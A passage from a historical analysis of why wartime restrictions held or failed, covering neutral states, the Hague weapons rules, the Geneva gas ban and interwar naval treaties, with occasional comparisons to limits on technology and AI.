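| Denmark | Airfields for attacking Norway | Non-aggression pact with Germany, 1939 | Gave in within hours |
| Norway | Atlantic bases and the winter route for Swedish iron ore | No guarantor | Fought for two months |
| Netherlands | Airfields facing Britain | No guarantor | Fought for five days |
| Belgium | A route into France | British and French guarantee and a German pledge, all from 1937 | Fought for 18 days |
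| Luxembourg | A route into France | None in force since 1919 | Overrun in a day |
| Sweden | Iron ore, which it was selling to Germany | No guarantor | Not invaded |
| Switzerland | Railways and finance, which Germany was already using | Declaration of 1815 | Not invaded |

Of the possible explanations, the value of the territory best fits Germany's decision to attack Belgium but not Switzerland. Belgium mobilised more than 600,000 men in 1940, a larger army than Switzerland's, and it had British and French support. Germany attacked anyway, and Britain and France had no further penalty to threaten because they were already at war with it. Sweden had no treaty of neutralisation but stayed out of the war. It sold Germany ore and let German soldiers travel across its territory.

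The Netherlands is the most useful case because it was neutral before both wars, but Germany treated it differently as its value to Germany changed. Before 1914 the German chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, dropped an earlier idea of crossing Dutch territory as well as Belgian because he wanted Germany to keep importing goods through neutral Dutch ports during a blockade. In 1940 Germany invaded because it wanted Dutch airfields for the war against Britain and feared that the British would use them first.

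Norway fits this explanation less well. Its neutrality was useful to Germany because ships carrying iron ore could travel through its coastal waters in relative safety. Germany gave up that benefit because it believed Britain would soon stop respecting those waters. Britain mined them on 8 April 1940, the day before Germany invaded. So even a belligerent that gains from a restriction may break it if it expects the enemy to do so first. The British treaties of 1870 addressed this fear.

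The explanation is weaker because it is easy to apply after the fact. If Hitler had invaded Switzerland in August 1940, the Alpine railways would now look like an obvious motive. These cases support the view that belligerents respect neutral territory when they have little to gain by entering it, but they cannot show how large a gain would lead a belligerent to invade.

### From territory to technology

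Restrictions on weapons or technology differ from neutrality in ways that mostly make them harder to maintain. Europe learned of the German invasion of Belgium within hours, without inspectors, and Britain could respond the same day. But a state that secretly exceeds a limit on missiles may go undetected for months, especially if the war has stopped inspections, and a guarantor cannot respond to a breach it has not discovered.

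A neutral state also has an army and strong reasons to defend its territory. Belgium refused to let German troops through in 1914, so Germany could cross only by invading, which made it much easier for British ministers to act. A cap on two enemies' weapons has no third party to resist a violation, unless some of the restricted equipment is in a country outside the war.

Neutrality and weapons limits also give belligerents different incentives. Switzerland was worth more to Germany as a working neutral economy than as a conquest, and Germany kept benefiting as long as it stayed out. A belligerent that keeps to a weapons limit usually gets only the enemy's restraint in return, which it may be unable to verify.

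The experience with guarantors is easier to apply to technology treaties. A guarantor had some influence when it was still outside the war, had the means to hurt whichever side broke the rule, and had committed itself beforehand. Britain met all three conditions in 1870. In 1914 it was still outside the war, but the German general staff doubted that it had the means to hurt Germany, and the Cabinet did not commit itself until after Germany had demanded passage through Belgium.

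## The Hague rules on gas, bullets, bombing and mines in the First World War

The invasion of Belgium broke a treaty about territory. The war soon tested agreements on weapons too, which most of the belligerents had made at peace conferences in The Hague in 1899 and 1907. Tsar Nicholas II of Russia had called the first conference hoping to freeze armaments, but the delegates could not agree on that and settled for restricting a few weapons in wartime. Because these rules were written for war, nobody could plausibly argue that its outbreak had ended them, but their texts gave states other ways to avoid being bound.

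### The five restrictions

The 1899 conference produced three declarations on new weapons. The *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* (ICRC) banned the use of "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or ...". Another banned bullets that "expand or flatten easily in the human body", as quoted by Finabel (2026), a European military research centre. The third banned dropping bombs from balloons or by similar new methods.

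The convention on land warfare, adopted in 1899 and revised in 1907, also prohibited poison and weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. In 1907 the delegates added a convention on automatic contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. Its preamble, in IIHL's *Convention (VIII) relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907), states that banning these mines was impossible, so the convention only regulates them.

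The Netherlands keeps the official lists of parties. Its Dutch Treaty Database shows that the gas declaration bound every European great power by 1914.

| Restriction | Great powers bound in August 1914 | Duration | General participation clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas projectiles (1899) | All except the United States | Unlimited | Yes |
| Expanding bullets (1899) | All except the United States | Unlimited | Yes |
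| Poison (1899 and 1907) | All, though Italy only under the 1899 version | Unlimited | Yes |
| Bombs from the air (1907) | Only Britain and the United States | Until the end of a third peace conference, which never met | Yes |
| Contact mines (1907) | All except Russia and Italy | Seven years, then indefinitely unless denounced | Yes |

Article VII of the mine convention, printed by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, contains a general participation clause, which makes the rules apply "only if all the belligerents are parties". The 1907 land-war convention has a similar clause. Serbia, at war from the first day, had ratified neither convention, so strictly speaking neither bound anyone.

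The 1899 declarations bound their parties until a non-party joined either side in the war. Serbia had ratified the gas and bullet declarations, and both probably remained in force until the United States entered the war in April 1917. Lawyers could also argue that poison was still banned under the 1899 land-war convention, which Serbia had ratified, or under customary law. The legal historian Miloš Vec notes in *Challenging the Laws of War by Technology, Blazing Nationalism and Militarism* (2017) that customary law already prohibited poison. The requirement that every belligerent be a party therefore weakened the mine rules far more than the gas rules.

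### Gas before Ypres

No army had a usable gas shell in 1899, so gas shells were easy to give up. The American delegate, Captain Alfred Mahan, still refused to sign the ban. He argued that nobody could yet know how such a shell would work, and that asphyxiating soldiers was no crueller than drowning sailors with a torpedo. Britain did not accede until 1907. Its note of accession, in the FCDO treaty series, omits the word "sole" and refers to projectiles "the object of which" is to spread gas. The authentic French text includes the word, which later proved useful to Germany.

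Lawyers gave gas little thought before the war. Vec found that several legal works of the period repeated the ban on poison without interpreting it, while others connected it with poisoned wells, food and weapons. Frantz Despagnet, a professor in Bordeaux, was one of the few writers to consider gas, and he compared poisoning the air with poisoning water.

France was the first to use chemicals in the war, firing small amounts of ethyl bromoacetate, a tear gas, in August 1914. The gas was not meant to kill, and whether it was "deleterious" was open to argument. In October German gunners at Neuve Chapelle fired shells that contained shrapnel as well as an irritant powder, so spreading the chemical was arguably not the shells' "sole object". In January 1915 the Germans fired about 18,000 tear-gas shells at the Russians at Bolimów, but it was too cold for the liquid to evaporate properly. According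 to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, the chemicals were ineffective in both battles.

### The cylinders at Ypres

Fritz Haber, the chemist who directed the German gas programme, then proposed releasing chlorine from steel cylinders and letting the wind carry it. This saved shells, which were scarce, and could produce a much denser cloud. On the afternoon of 22 April 1915, German troops north of Ypres opened nearly 6,000 cylinders along six or seven kilometres of front. Arms Control Law's *First modern chemical warfare* (2013) puts the amount released at 150 to 168 tonnes. The French and Algerian troops opposite had no masks, and many of them fled. The Germans took some 1,800 prisoners but had too few reserves to exploit the gap.

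Estimates of the dead vary widely. Scientific American's *A War of Poison Gas, 1915* gives just over 1,000 French dead, while Hughes (2015) in The Independent gives 5,000 dead and 10,000 injured. Many historians think wartime propaganda inflated the higher figures. The Germans captured the ground where most of the victims lay, so the French could not count them.

The attack released gas from cylinders, which are not projectiles, so on a literal reading it did not break the gas declaration. Richard Denman, a British member of Parliament, raised this point in the House of Commons on 18 May. Hansard's *HC Deb 18 May 1915 vol 71 cc2119-20* (1915) records the reply of Harold Tennant, the war minister's deputy. He conceded that the declaration's terms covered only projectiles, but said the ban was obviously aimed at the spread of gas rather than the means of spreading it.

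Tennant could have made a stronger case from the land-war convention, which forbids poison however an army delivers it. But even on the Allied side, Antoine Pillet, a law professor at the Sorbonne, wrote in 1918 that the poison rule covered only liquids and solids, because the conference had dealt with gas in a separate rule. On his reading, neither rule covered chlorine released from a cylinder.

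There is little evidence that Germany chose cylinders because of this loophole. Haber said in 1923 that the chief of the general staff, Erich von Falkenhayn, seemed to have reviewed the law himself and was sure that his orders did not violate it, but Haber had his own reputation to defend. Vec cites the historian Isabel Hull's finding that no surviving document explains the decision. The shell shortage and the failures at Neuve Chapelle and Bolimów would have been reason enough to use cylinders.

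Germany officially defended itself by claiming that the French had started the gas warfare. On 17 April, five days before the chlorine attack, it accused the British in a communiqué of using asphyxiating gas near Ypres. The *German Statement on the Use of Poison Gas* (1915), issued through the press on 25 June, reproduced a French War Ministry memorandum of 21 February on gas weapons. France had used irritants first, but Germany had fired its own chemical shells in October and January, so the February memorandum cannot have prompted its programme. Vec reports that modern scholars firmly reject the claim that the chlorine attack was a reprisal.

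### Retaliation and escalation

Some German commanders disliked the plan. Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria worried that the Allies would copy it and benefit from the wind, which usually blew from the west. But Simon Jones (2015) explains in *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War* that the Germans believed the Allies could not reply in kind. This was reasonable in the short run, because Germany had by far the largest chemical industry in Europe and had supplied all of France's imported liquid chlorine before the war. The threat of retaliation gave Germany little reason to keep the ban as long as it expected to be the only side able to break it on a large scale.

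France decided within two days to retaliate. Its government considered that the German attack had released it from the declaration, which is an argument from reciprocity. In a 2 June press release for foreign governments, it instead used the language of reprisal, promising to do whatever was necessary to stop the Germans from continuing.

The British Cabinet took several meetings to approve the use of gas. In his June despatch (*Sir John French on the Use of Poison Gas*), Sir John French, the British commander in France, expressed regret and surprise that the German army, which claimed to be chivalrous, had stooped to using it. He also urged the war minister, Lord Kitchener, to use gas against the Germans. The British released chlorine at Loos on 25 September 1915, in almost still air. Some of it drifted back, and within three days it had injured more than 2,600 British soldiers and killed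 seven. If Tennant was right about the declaration, this attack also violated it, unless it counted as a reprisal.

Both sides had basic protection against chlorine within weeks, so their chemists looked for chemicals that would defeat that protection. In December 1915 the Germans released phosgene, which is harder to notice than chlorine and can kill a day or two later. The French fired lethal gas shells at Verdun in February 1916, and the Germans followed in March. In July 1917 Germany introduced mustard gas, an oily liquid that burns the skin through clothing and stays on the ground for days. German guns fired about 2,500 tonnes of it in the first ten days. The French began firing their own in the spring of 1918 and the British in September.

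By then the argument about cylinders no longer mattered, because artillery delivered roughly 85 per cent of the gas used in the war. By the armistice, about half the shells Germany was firing contained gas. Carnegie Council's *The Rise and Fall and Rise of Chemical Weapons* suggests that both sides violated the spirit of the Hague rules, if not the letter. That may be true of the cylinder attack at Ypres, but the lethal gas shells of 1916 violated the letter too. Mustard gas, the most damaging gas of the war, may not have violated the gas ban, because it appeared three months after American entry had probably ended the declaration's legal force.

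In February 1918 the International Committee of the Red Cross appealed to the belligerents to give up gas by agreement. The Allies answered that their own use was a reprisal. In Vec's view, they thereby implicitly admitted that gas was illegal, as Germany had with its excuse in 1915. If the Allies had meant "reprisal" strictly, they could have responded to the appeal by offering to stop. No agreement followed, and both sides planned to use more gas in 1919. The disarmament blog The Trench describes gas by 1918 as one of many nuisances for soldiers at the front, like rain, rats and shelling.

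Estimates of the total quantity of gas used range from about 110,000 to 125,000 tonnes. The number of victims is less certain. Jones puts it at half a million, Hughes at a million, and another common estimate is 1.3 million, including about 90,000 deaths. The Russian losses are especially disputed. British medical records, which are better though incomplete, show that gas injured far more people than it killed. From July 1917 to November 1918, clearing stations admitted about 161,000 British gas casualties, of whom just over one per cent died.

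### Bullets

The ban on expanding bullets held much better. Britain had developed such a bullet for its colonial wars at the Dum Dum arsenal near Calcutta and defended it at the 1899 conference. But Britain joined the declaration on 30 August 1907, the same day it accepted the gas ban. In 1914 each side accused the other of using "dum-dums", and the Kaiser complained about them to President Wilson. Some soldiers probably cut or reversed their bullets, but none of the main armies on the Western Front issued expanding ammunition as standard.

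The bullet declaration's wording helped, since it gave examples of the forbidden designs, and anyone who captured a cartridge could check it. But the banned bullet's low military value was probably more important. A fully jacketed bullet feeds reliably through a machine gun, penetrates better, and usually puts a soldier out of action anyway. An army that broke the rule would have gained very little and invited the enemy to break it too. The bullet and gas declarations had nearly the same parties and the same participation clause, so neither factor can explain why the bullet declaration fared so much better.

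### Bombs from the air

The 1907 bombing declaration failed because most of the great powers had not accepted it. In 1899, Germany, France, Russia, Italy, Austria-Hungary and Japan had agreed to a five-year ban, which expired in September 1905. By 1907 aircraft had become more promising, and according to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907* (1907), this made many states more reserved, especially the great powers. None of the six that had accepted the first ban ratified the second. Britain, which had refused the first, ratified the second. It had an obvious interest in the ban because its navy protected the island from everything except aircraft.

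The declaration applied only in a war between its parties, and none of Britain's main enemies was a party. A German airship bombed Liège in the first week of the war, and British naval aircraft attacked airship sheds in Germany that autumn. Neither attack broke the declaration. German raids eventually killed about 1,400 people in Britain, and Allied aircraft killed several hundred in Germany.

The declaration did not apply to these attacks because some of the belligerents were not parties to it, but a weaker rule on land war covered some of them. The 1907 conference had failed to agree on a permanent ban on bombing and instead added the words "by whatever means" to the article that prohibits bombarding undefended towns. The article does not define "undefended", so a city with anti-aircraft guns could count as defended. The raids gave every large city a reason to install such guns, which left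 bombing largely outside the rule.

### Mines at sea

The mine convention requires anchored mines to become harmless if they break loose, and drifting mines to become harmless within an hour after the crew that laid them loses control of them. It also forbids mining an enemy's coasts and ports with the "sole object" of intercepting merchant ships. This wording was even easier to evade than the similar wording on gas, because any minelayer could claim to be targeting warships. France and Germany made reservations rejecting even this limit. Belligerents must also announce their minefields, but only as soon as military needs permit.

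A German ship began laying mines off the Suffolk coast within a day of Britain's entry into the war, and one of them sank the cruiser *Amphion*. In November 1914 Britain declared the whole North Sea a military area and warned neutral ships that they entered it at their own risk. In 1918 the British and American navies laid about 70,000 mines between Orkney and Norway. The Hague convention on mines does not specify how much of the open sea a belligerent may mine, so it was hard to call this barrier a breach. Many mines broke loose and stayed live, and some washed up on Dutch beaches.

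The mine rules were weakly worded, not all the belligerents were parties to them, and mines were too valuable for either side to give up. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a US Naval War College study, finds that the convention has never strictly applied in any war but that it still influenced the customary law on sea mines.

### Did the law make any difference?

Sceptics argue that the Hague rules were worthless where they mattered. The gas ban held for less than nine months of the war, although every major belligerent had accepted it. The German general staff had published a manual in 1902 that allowed any means necessary to achieve a war's aim, limited only by military custom. Even Hans Wehberg, a German jurist and pacifist, wrote in 1910 that in an extreme case a belligerent could breach every principle of the law of war. The bullet ban does not refute the sceptics, because armies hardly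 wanted the bullets it prohibited.

The opposing view is that the law delayed the use of gas and forced governments to justify themselves. In *A Scrap of Paper*, Hull defends the importance of law in the war more broadly and regards Germany as unusually contemptuous of it. The timing gives little support to the claim about delay, at least for Germany, which fired its first chemical shells less than three months into the war. Shells that did not work and the time needed to prepare cylinders easily explain the six months that passed before its first cylinder attack.

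The evidence of delay is better for France. In June 1915 it ordered shells filled with hydrocyanic acid, a lethal poison, but postponed using them because they would have obviously violated the 1899 declaration. French gunners first fired lethal gas shells in February 1916. The ban therefore seems to have delayed one kind of weapon for some months, even after Germany had broken it in spirit, though a shortage of chemicals would have slowed France's gas programme anyway.

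The claim that the law forced states to justify themselves is more convincing. Germany prepared an accusation before Ypres and published a defence afterwards, and the Allies called their own gas a reprisal. Neither side would have needed these arguments if nobody had cared about the rule. But having to make them was only a small burden on the governments. Vec finds that official protests were surprisingly few and that newspapers often ignored gas altogether, whereas the violation of Belgian neutrality brought much louder condemnation. The doctrine of reprisal also made escalation easier, because each side could present its next step as an answer to the other's last one.

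The law may have influenced the form of the early attacks more than their timing. Shells that mixed chemicals with shrapnel did not have spreading gas as their "sole object", and cylinders were not "projectiles", so both fell outside the wording of the ban, whether or not the Germans chose them for that reason. The 1925 Geneva Protocol dropped both phrases and banned the use of poisonous gas in war by any means. Better wording alone would probably not have saved the earlier ban, since the broader rule against poison was already in place in 1915 and did not prevent the gas attacks. Germany expected to gain from using gas and did not expect its enemies to retaliate with it quickly. Once Germany had used gas successfully, its enemies were unwilling to do without it.

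## The ban on poison gas in the Second World War

After the First World War, governments tried again to ban gas, and in 1925 they agreed on the Geneva Protocol. Italy broke it within eight years of ratifying it. But the great powers hardly used gas against one another from 1939 to 1945, even though they had produced about twice as much of it as armies had used in the previous war. The United States, one of these powers, had never ratified the protocol.

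### A promise not to strike first

*The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2026) traces the ban on poison gas to a conference on the arms trade, where the United States proposed banning exports of the gas. Countries without a chemical industry objected that this would leave them unable to match a neighbour that made its own. The delegates dropped the export ban and agreed not to use gas. They extended the promise to bacteriological weapons at Poland's insistence.

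The protocol bans only the use of gas in war. States may still develop, make and stockpile it. The protocol provides for no inspectors and sets no penalty for a breach.

The protocol binds its parties only "as between themselves", which leaves them free to use gas against states that have not joined. Zanders reads it as a contract that no longer applies once one side breaks it. Britain, France and the Soviet Union made this explicit when they ratified, with reservations under which the protocol ceases to bind them towards any enemy whose forces, or whose allies' forces, violate it. A state with such a reservation could therefore answer gas with gas without having to call it a reprisal. Between these states, the protocol was in effect a promise not to use gas first.

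By 1939 most major powers had ratified it, as *Geneva Protocol, 17 June 1925* notes, but Japan and the United States had not.

| State | Position in September 1939 | Gas on the battlefield, 1935–45 |
|---|---|---|
| France | Party since 1926, with reservations | None |
| Soviet Union | Party since 1928, with reservations | None confirmed |
| Italy | Party since 1928 | Ethiopia |
| Germany | Party since 1929 | Perhaps one local case |
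| Britain | Party since 1930, with reservations | None |
| Japan | Signed but not ratified | China |
| United States | Signed but not ratified | None |

In the US Senate, David Reed of Pennsylvania argued that the ban would force American soldiers to shoot or stab enemies they could instead have blinded with gas for an hour. The Senate sent the Geneva Protocol back to committee in 1926 and did not approve it until 1974. Japan ratified the protocol only in 1970, but during the war it was still a party to the 1899 declaration on gas shells.

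### Ethiopia and China

Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935. Ethiopia had joined the protocol that autumn, so both states were parties when Italian aircraft began dropping mustard gas in December. The Ethiopian soldiers had almost no protection, and many had no shoes. They also had no gas of their own.

Italy called its gas attacks a reprisal for Ethiopian atrocities. But other states' reservations to the treaty allowed gas only in response to gas, and Italy had not made even those reservations. Italy also argued that Ethiopia did not deserve "the rank of a civilized nation" (quoted in Price and Tannenwald, *Norms and Deterrence*). The League of Nations had already imposed economic sanctions on Italy for the invasion, but these did not cover oil. It added no sanctions for the use of gas, and lifted the existing ones in July 1936, after Italy had won.

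Japan started using irritant gases soon after it invaded China in 1937 and later moved on to mustard gas. Welles's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that in 1942 the Chinese foreign minister, T. V. Soong, reported gas shells and gas bombs in the eastern province of Chekiang and asked Washington to threaten retaliation. President Franklin Roosevelt made the threat in *Statement by President Roosevelt on June 5, 1942*, warning that the United States would retaliate "in kind and in full measure" if Japan persisted.

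Roosevelt took no action despite repeated reports of Japanese gas attacks. His advisers blamed the attacks on local commanders. The historian Barton Bernstein agrees with them in *Why We Didn’t Use Poison Gas in World War II* (American Heritage, 1985), but Japanese orders that have since come to light show that the high command in Tokyo had authorised gas. The British army also preferred to ignore the attacks, because it feared that Japan would respond to retaliation by using gas against India.

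### Restraint in Europe

When war broke out in September 1939, Britain and Germany exchanged pledges not to use gas first. Within weeks, Polish troops defending a bridge at Jasło used mustard gas and killed several Germans. According to Legro's *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (1994), the German command assumed, correctly but on little evidence, that the Polish leadership had not ordered the attack. General Franz Halder, the army's chief of staff, stopped the foreign ministry from using the incident as propaganda. In the summer of 1941, German units reported five Soviet gas attacks. Twelve soldiers had mustard burns, but the high command decided the evidence was too weak to act on.

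Historians still dispute whether German troops pumped gas into quarries near Kerch, in Crimea, where Soviet soldiers were holding out in 1942. Neither side made gas part of its operations on the Eastern Front.

Germany used gas to murder millions of captives, most of them Jews, in gas chambers and vans. Because this was genocide rather than a method of fighting, it does not count as a breach of the battlefield ban, but it rules out moral scruple as Hitler's reason for holding back from gas warfare. Some Americans urged Roosevelt to threaten Germany with gas unless the killing stopped, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff replied that the matter was outside their responsibility.

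### How close the powers came

In June 1940, when a German invasion seemed imminent, the head of the British army, Sir John Dill, proposed spraying gas on the landing beaches even if the Germans had not used any. The Herald reports that his staff were appalled. The director of home defence warned that Britain would lose the moral advantage of keeping its pledges and risk retaliation against a crowded island. Another general wrote that "some of us would begin to wonder whether it really mattered which side won". Winston Churchill, the new prime minister, sided with Dill. The air force assigned twelve squadrons to the task, so Britain would probably have broken the protocol if the Germans had landed.

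The worst accident happened at Bari in southern Italy on 2 December 1943. German bombers hit an American ship, the *John Harvey*, which was secretly carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs in case Germany started a gas war. The gas spread through the harbour, where sailors were trying to swim to safety, and drifted over the town. It injured more than 600 soldiers and sailors and killed at least 83 of them, along with an unknown number of civilians. The Allies censored the medical reports. When it became clear that the secret would get out, they prepared a statement that they would use gas only if the enemy did so first.

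That had been Roosevelt's declared policy since June 1943. Citing reports that the Axis was preparing to use gas, he promised full and swift retaliation if it did, but said the United States would "under no circumstances" use gas first. Berlin radio answered that the Allies were looking for an alibi to use weapons "barred by international agreements", according to the Evening Post's *German Repudiation* (1943). In February 1944 the Vatican's envoy in Washington passed on a promise, listed in the State Department's *Assurance by the Japanese Government that it would not use poison gas* (1944), that Japan would not use gas if the United States did not. Neither country had ratified the protocol, but their promises amounted to much the same arrangement.

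On 6 July 1944, with German flying bombs falling on London, Churchill asked his military advisers for a "cold-blooded calculation" of whether using gas would benefit Britain. He thought it absurd to consider morality, and said he would use gas if it were a matter of life or death or would shorten the war by a year. His advisers reported that using gas would divert bombers from more useful targets, would not be decisive, and would expose British cities to retaliation. *Churchill and Gas Warfare* (2013) stresses that their reasons for rejecting it were entirely military. Churchill gave way, complaining that he could not "make head against the parsons and the warriors at the same time".

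The Geneva Protocol might not have barred Britain from using gas against Germany. Under Britain's reservation, the ban did not apply to any enemy whose allies used gas, and Germany's ally Japan had been using it for years.

German chemists discovered tabun, the first nerve agent, in 1936, and German factories made about 12,000 tonnes of it during the war. Churchill's advisers did not know about it, and no Allied country had anything like it. But Otto Ambros, a chemical company director, later recalled telling Hitler in 1943 that the Allies could probably make it too. If his account is right, this mistake helped to keep the most dangerous gas of the war in storage. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, adds the practical reasons that Germany had few of its newest agents in usable form when the war began and later ran short of raw materials.

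The United States came closest to using gas when it had least reason to fear retaliation. After the heavy losses on Iwo Jima, General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, wanted to use gas on Okinawa, and in May 1945 he proposed using it against Japanese troops who refused to surrender. Germany had just been defeated. Japan had produced only 7,500 tons of gas, compared with 135,000 tons in the United States, and could hardly deliver it outside its home islands and China. American public support for using gas had risen from about a quarter to nearly 40 per cent. General Joseph Stilwell pointed out that the United States was "not bound in any way". Of Truman's senior military advisers, only Admiral William Leahy objected, citing Roosevelt's promise.

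Marshall apparently never took the plan to Truman, and Japan surrendered before the planned invasion. Bernstein thinks Truman might have agreed to use gas if the fighting had lasted into the winter.

### Fear of retaliation

Churchill believed that the Germans had not gassed the Normandy beaches because "they fear the retaliation". This explanation also fits Italy's use of gas in Ethiopia and Japan's in China, where the victims could not reply in kind. Both countries were more restrained against stronger enemies. Italy did not use gas against the British in North Africa, and Japan, apart from a few minor incidents, did not use it against British or American troops.

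The Eastern Front is further evidence for it. Germany let some three million Soviet prisoners die and openly flouted the laws of war there, but it did not start a gas war. In 1942 Churchill publicly promised to gas German cities if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union, which made Britain a kind of guarantor of the ban. The British chiefs of staff disliked the promise because they could not check a Soviet claim that Germany had used gas.

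Price and Tannenwald object that fear of retaliation cannot explain why the United States did not use gas against Japan in 1945, or why armies did not use it in Korea and Vietnam, where the enemy had none. (The United States did use tear gas in Vietnam and denied that the Geneva Protocol covered it.) They also ask why governments feared retaliation with gas so much more than retaliation with bombs. Britain and Germany bombed each other's cities even though each could retaliate.

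### Armed forces that did not want it

Legro's answer is that the British and German armed forces disliked gas. British officers remembered it from the First World War as a nuisance that involved civilian chemists in military affairs, and the air force did not want to carry it in place of explosives. German doctrine depended on fast movement, which gas would have hampered. Both militaries therefore explained away incidents that could have served as a pretext for using gas. The British air force, by contrast, had built its strategy around bombing. When German aircraft bombed London by accident in August 1940, Britain bombed Berlin the next night.

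Legro's argument accounts well for Jasło and Bari, which a frightened or eager army could easily have treated as the start of a gas war. It accounts less well for Ethiopia and China. Legro studied only Britain and Germany, and extending his argument would require Italian and Japanese officers to have favored gas more than British and German officers did. They may have, but that cannot explain why the Japanese army used gas on Chinese soldiers and generally not on American ones.

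### A taboo with exceptions

The political scientist Richard Price considers it decisive that gas had acquired a stigma that other terrible weapons escaped. He and Tannenwald argue that armies were unprepared for gas partly because law and public opinion had kept it from becoming an ordinary weapon. They trace much of this to accident. In the 1920s the chemical industry's lobbyists exaggerated the danger of gas to win tariffs and funding, but their claims instead strengthened the case for a ban.

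On this view, Ethiopia and China were exceptions because the taboo applied among states that considered one another civilised. Italy's excuse fits this explanation closely, but the Eastern Front does not, since the Nazis did not consider the Soviet population civilised and still refrained from gas warfare.

The taboo explains American restraint more persuasively. Roosevelt called gas inhuman, and Bernstein argues that the president's known opposition discouraged military planners from even working on its first use. A 1944 survey of American soldiers in Hawaii, described in *Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo*, found that 24 per cent wanted to use gas first against Japan, while 67 per cent would use it only in retaliation. Hardly any objected to gas as such, but most accepted a ban on first use, which was roughly the rule that the protocol and its reservations had laid down.

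### A weapon of limited use

Armies may also have given up little by not using gas. The blog essay *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?* (2020) argues that gas does not work within modern tactical systems. The New Republic's *Poison Gas in War* made a narrower argument during the war, pointing out that mustard gas on Soviet soil would have slowed the advancing Germans themselves. If so, we would expect armies to use gas mainly against troops without masks, as they did in Ethiopia and much of China. Fear of retaliation would lead us to expect the same pattern, because an enemy without gas usually has poor protection too.

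But commanders did see uses for gas. An American expert concluded after the war that German gas could have delayed the Normandy landings by six months. In *Poison Gas*, a reply to a reader, Bernstein concedes that gas is hard to use well, but notes that this did not seem to worry Marshall or Douglas MacArthur, the commander in the Pacific.

Fear of retaliation best explains which armies suffered gas attacks, and Legro's argument best explains why incidents between the great powers did not escalate. The stigma against gas mattered most where retaliation was unlikely, but the war ended before anyone could see whether it would have restrained Truman. The protocol's effect is harder to isolate, since Italy used gas despite being bound by it and the United States refrained without being bound. The protocol did at least give governments a simple rule to follow. In 1944 British chiefs worried that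 American white phosphorus, a smoke and incendiary weapon, might violate it and give Germany a reason to use gas.

### Iraq's gas and the ban on possession

Iraq invaded Iran in 1980 and was using mustard gas against Iranian troops by 1983. In 1984 it became the first state to use a nerve agent in battle. Both countries were parties to the protocol, and Iran at first had no gas to retaliate with. UN experts confirmed the attacks in March 1984, but the Security Council did not name Iraq as the user until 1986 and never imposed sanctions for it. The United States continued to give Iraq military intelligence. Gas injured tens of thousands of Iranians, and in March 1988 it killed thousands of Kurdish civilians in the Iraqi town of Halabja.

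Iraq denied using gas until the last year of its war with Iran. It then claimed a right to defend its territory, but still professed support for the ban. In July 1988 the foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, told critics that it was easy to object from "a civilized continent". Price and Tannenwald see the taboo growing stronger in this period, because Iraq never argued, as Germany had in the First World War, that gas was no crueller than other weapons. That may be so, but Iraq gave up very little by denying its use of gas, and the gas helped it on the battlefield. In 1991 Iraq had gas but did not use it against an American-led coalition that could punish it severely.

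The Iran-Iraq war led to a standing procedure for the UN Secretary-General to investigate alleged gas attacks, and it added urgency to the negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which bans possession as well as use. A 1972 convention had already banned possession of biological weapons, but it didn't provide for inspections. Parties to the 1993 convention must declare their chemical weapons and destroy them under international inspection. Since the convention makes no exception for retaliation, most states have withdrawn their old reservations to the Geneva Protocol. The United States destroyed the last of the declared stockpiles in 2023.

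The convention thus removed the threat of retaliation in kind, which had probably done most to protect the great powers' soldiers in the Second World War. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Price (2013), in *Taboo or Not Taboo*, argued that the attack was strengthening the norm against chemical weapons, since both sides in the civil war denied responsibility. But Syria had not given up all its chemicals, and in April 2017 its air force dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun. The United States responded by firing 59 cruise missiles at the air base the aircraft had flown from.

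## Limits on warships and submarine warfare, 1922–1945

The powers that refrained from using gas against one another in the Second World War had also accepted limits on building warships, under treaties of 1922, 1930 and 1936, and a separate rule requiring submarines to ensure the safety of a merchant ship's crew before sinking the ship. The treaties legally allowed parties to stop complying with the building limits in wartime, but the limits had largely collapsed before anyone needed that provision. The submarine rule had no such provision and stayed legally binding throughout the war, but it restrained hardly anyone.

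### The Washington Treaty

The 1922 Washington Treaty limited capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. Britain and the United States could eventually have 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions the parties could not begin building any for ten years. The treaty also capped aircraft carriers, and it barred the United States, Britain and Japan from adding to their fortifications on most of their Pacific islands.

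The treaty, printed in full in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) in Foreign Relations of the United States, lists by name every capital ship each party could keep. The United States, Britain and Japan had to dispose of the rest. They had six months to make most of these ships incapable of fighting and another year to sink them, break them up or convert them into targets. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, had opened the conference by proposing to scrap 66 ships, built or under construction, totaling almost 1.9 million tons, and the final terms followed his plan closely. In 1924 the US Navy sank the battleship *Washington*, which was about three-quarters finished. The United States and Japan each turned two unfinished capital ships into carriers, as the treaty allowed.

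The treaty did not provide for inspections, but a battleship took three or four years to build and was hard to hide. The treaty therefore had a long breakout time (the time a party that stops complying needs to obtain what the treaty forbids), probably much longer than a limit on AI would have.

Costlow, an analyst at the National Institute for Public Policy, argues that the limits only confirmed what the governments already wanted. In 1919, Britain had told its armed forces to assume in their planning that it would fight no great war for ten years. The governments' existing preferences explain why they agreed so easily, but probably none of them would have scrapped nearly finished battleships without knowing that its rivals were doing the same.

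The competition moved to cruisers, because the treaty limited their size to 10,000 tons but not their number. The five powers built more than 50 cruisers close to that limit, and some Italian and Japanese ships secretly exceeded it. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 capped the cruisers of Britain, the United States and Japan and extended the pause in battleship building to the end of 1936.

### How Article XXII worked

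Article XXII of the Washington Treaty is the model of a wartime suspension clause. A party engaged in a war that it judged to affect its naval defence could suspend its obligations "for the period of hostilities" after notifying the other parties that the emergency required it. The obligations would return when the fighting ended, without a new agreement.

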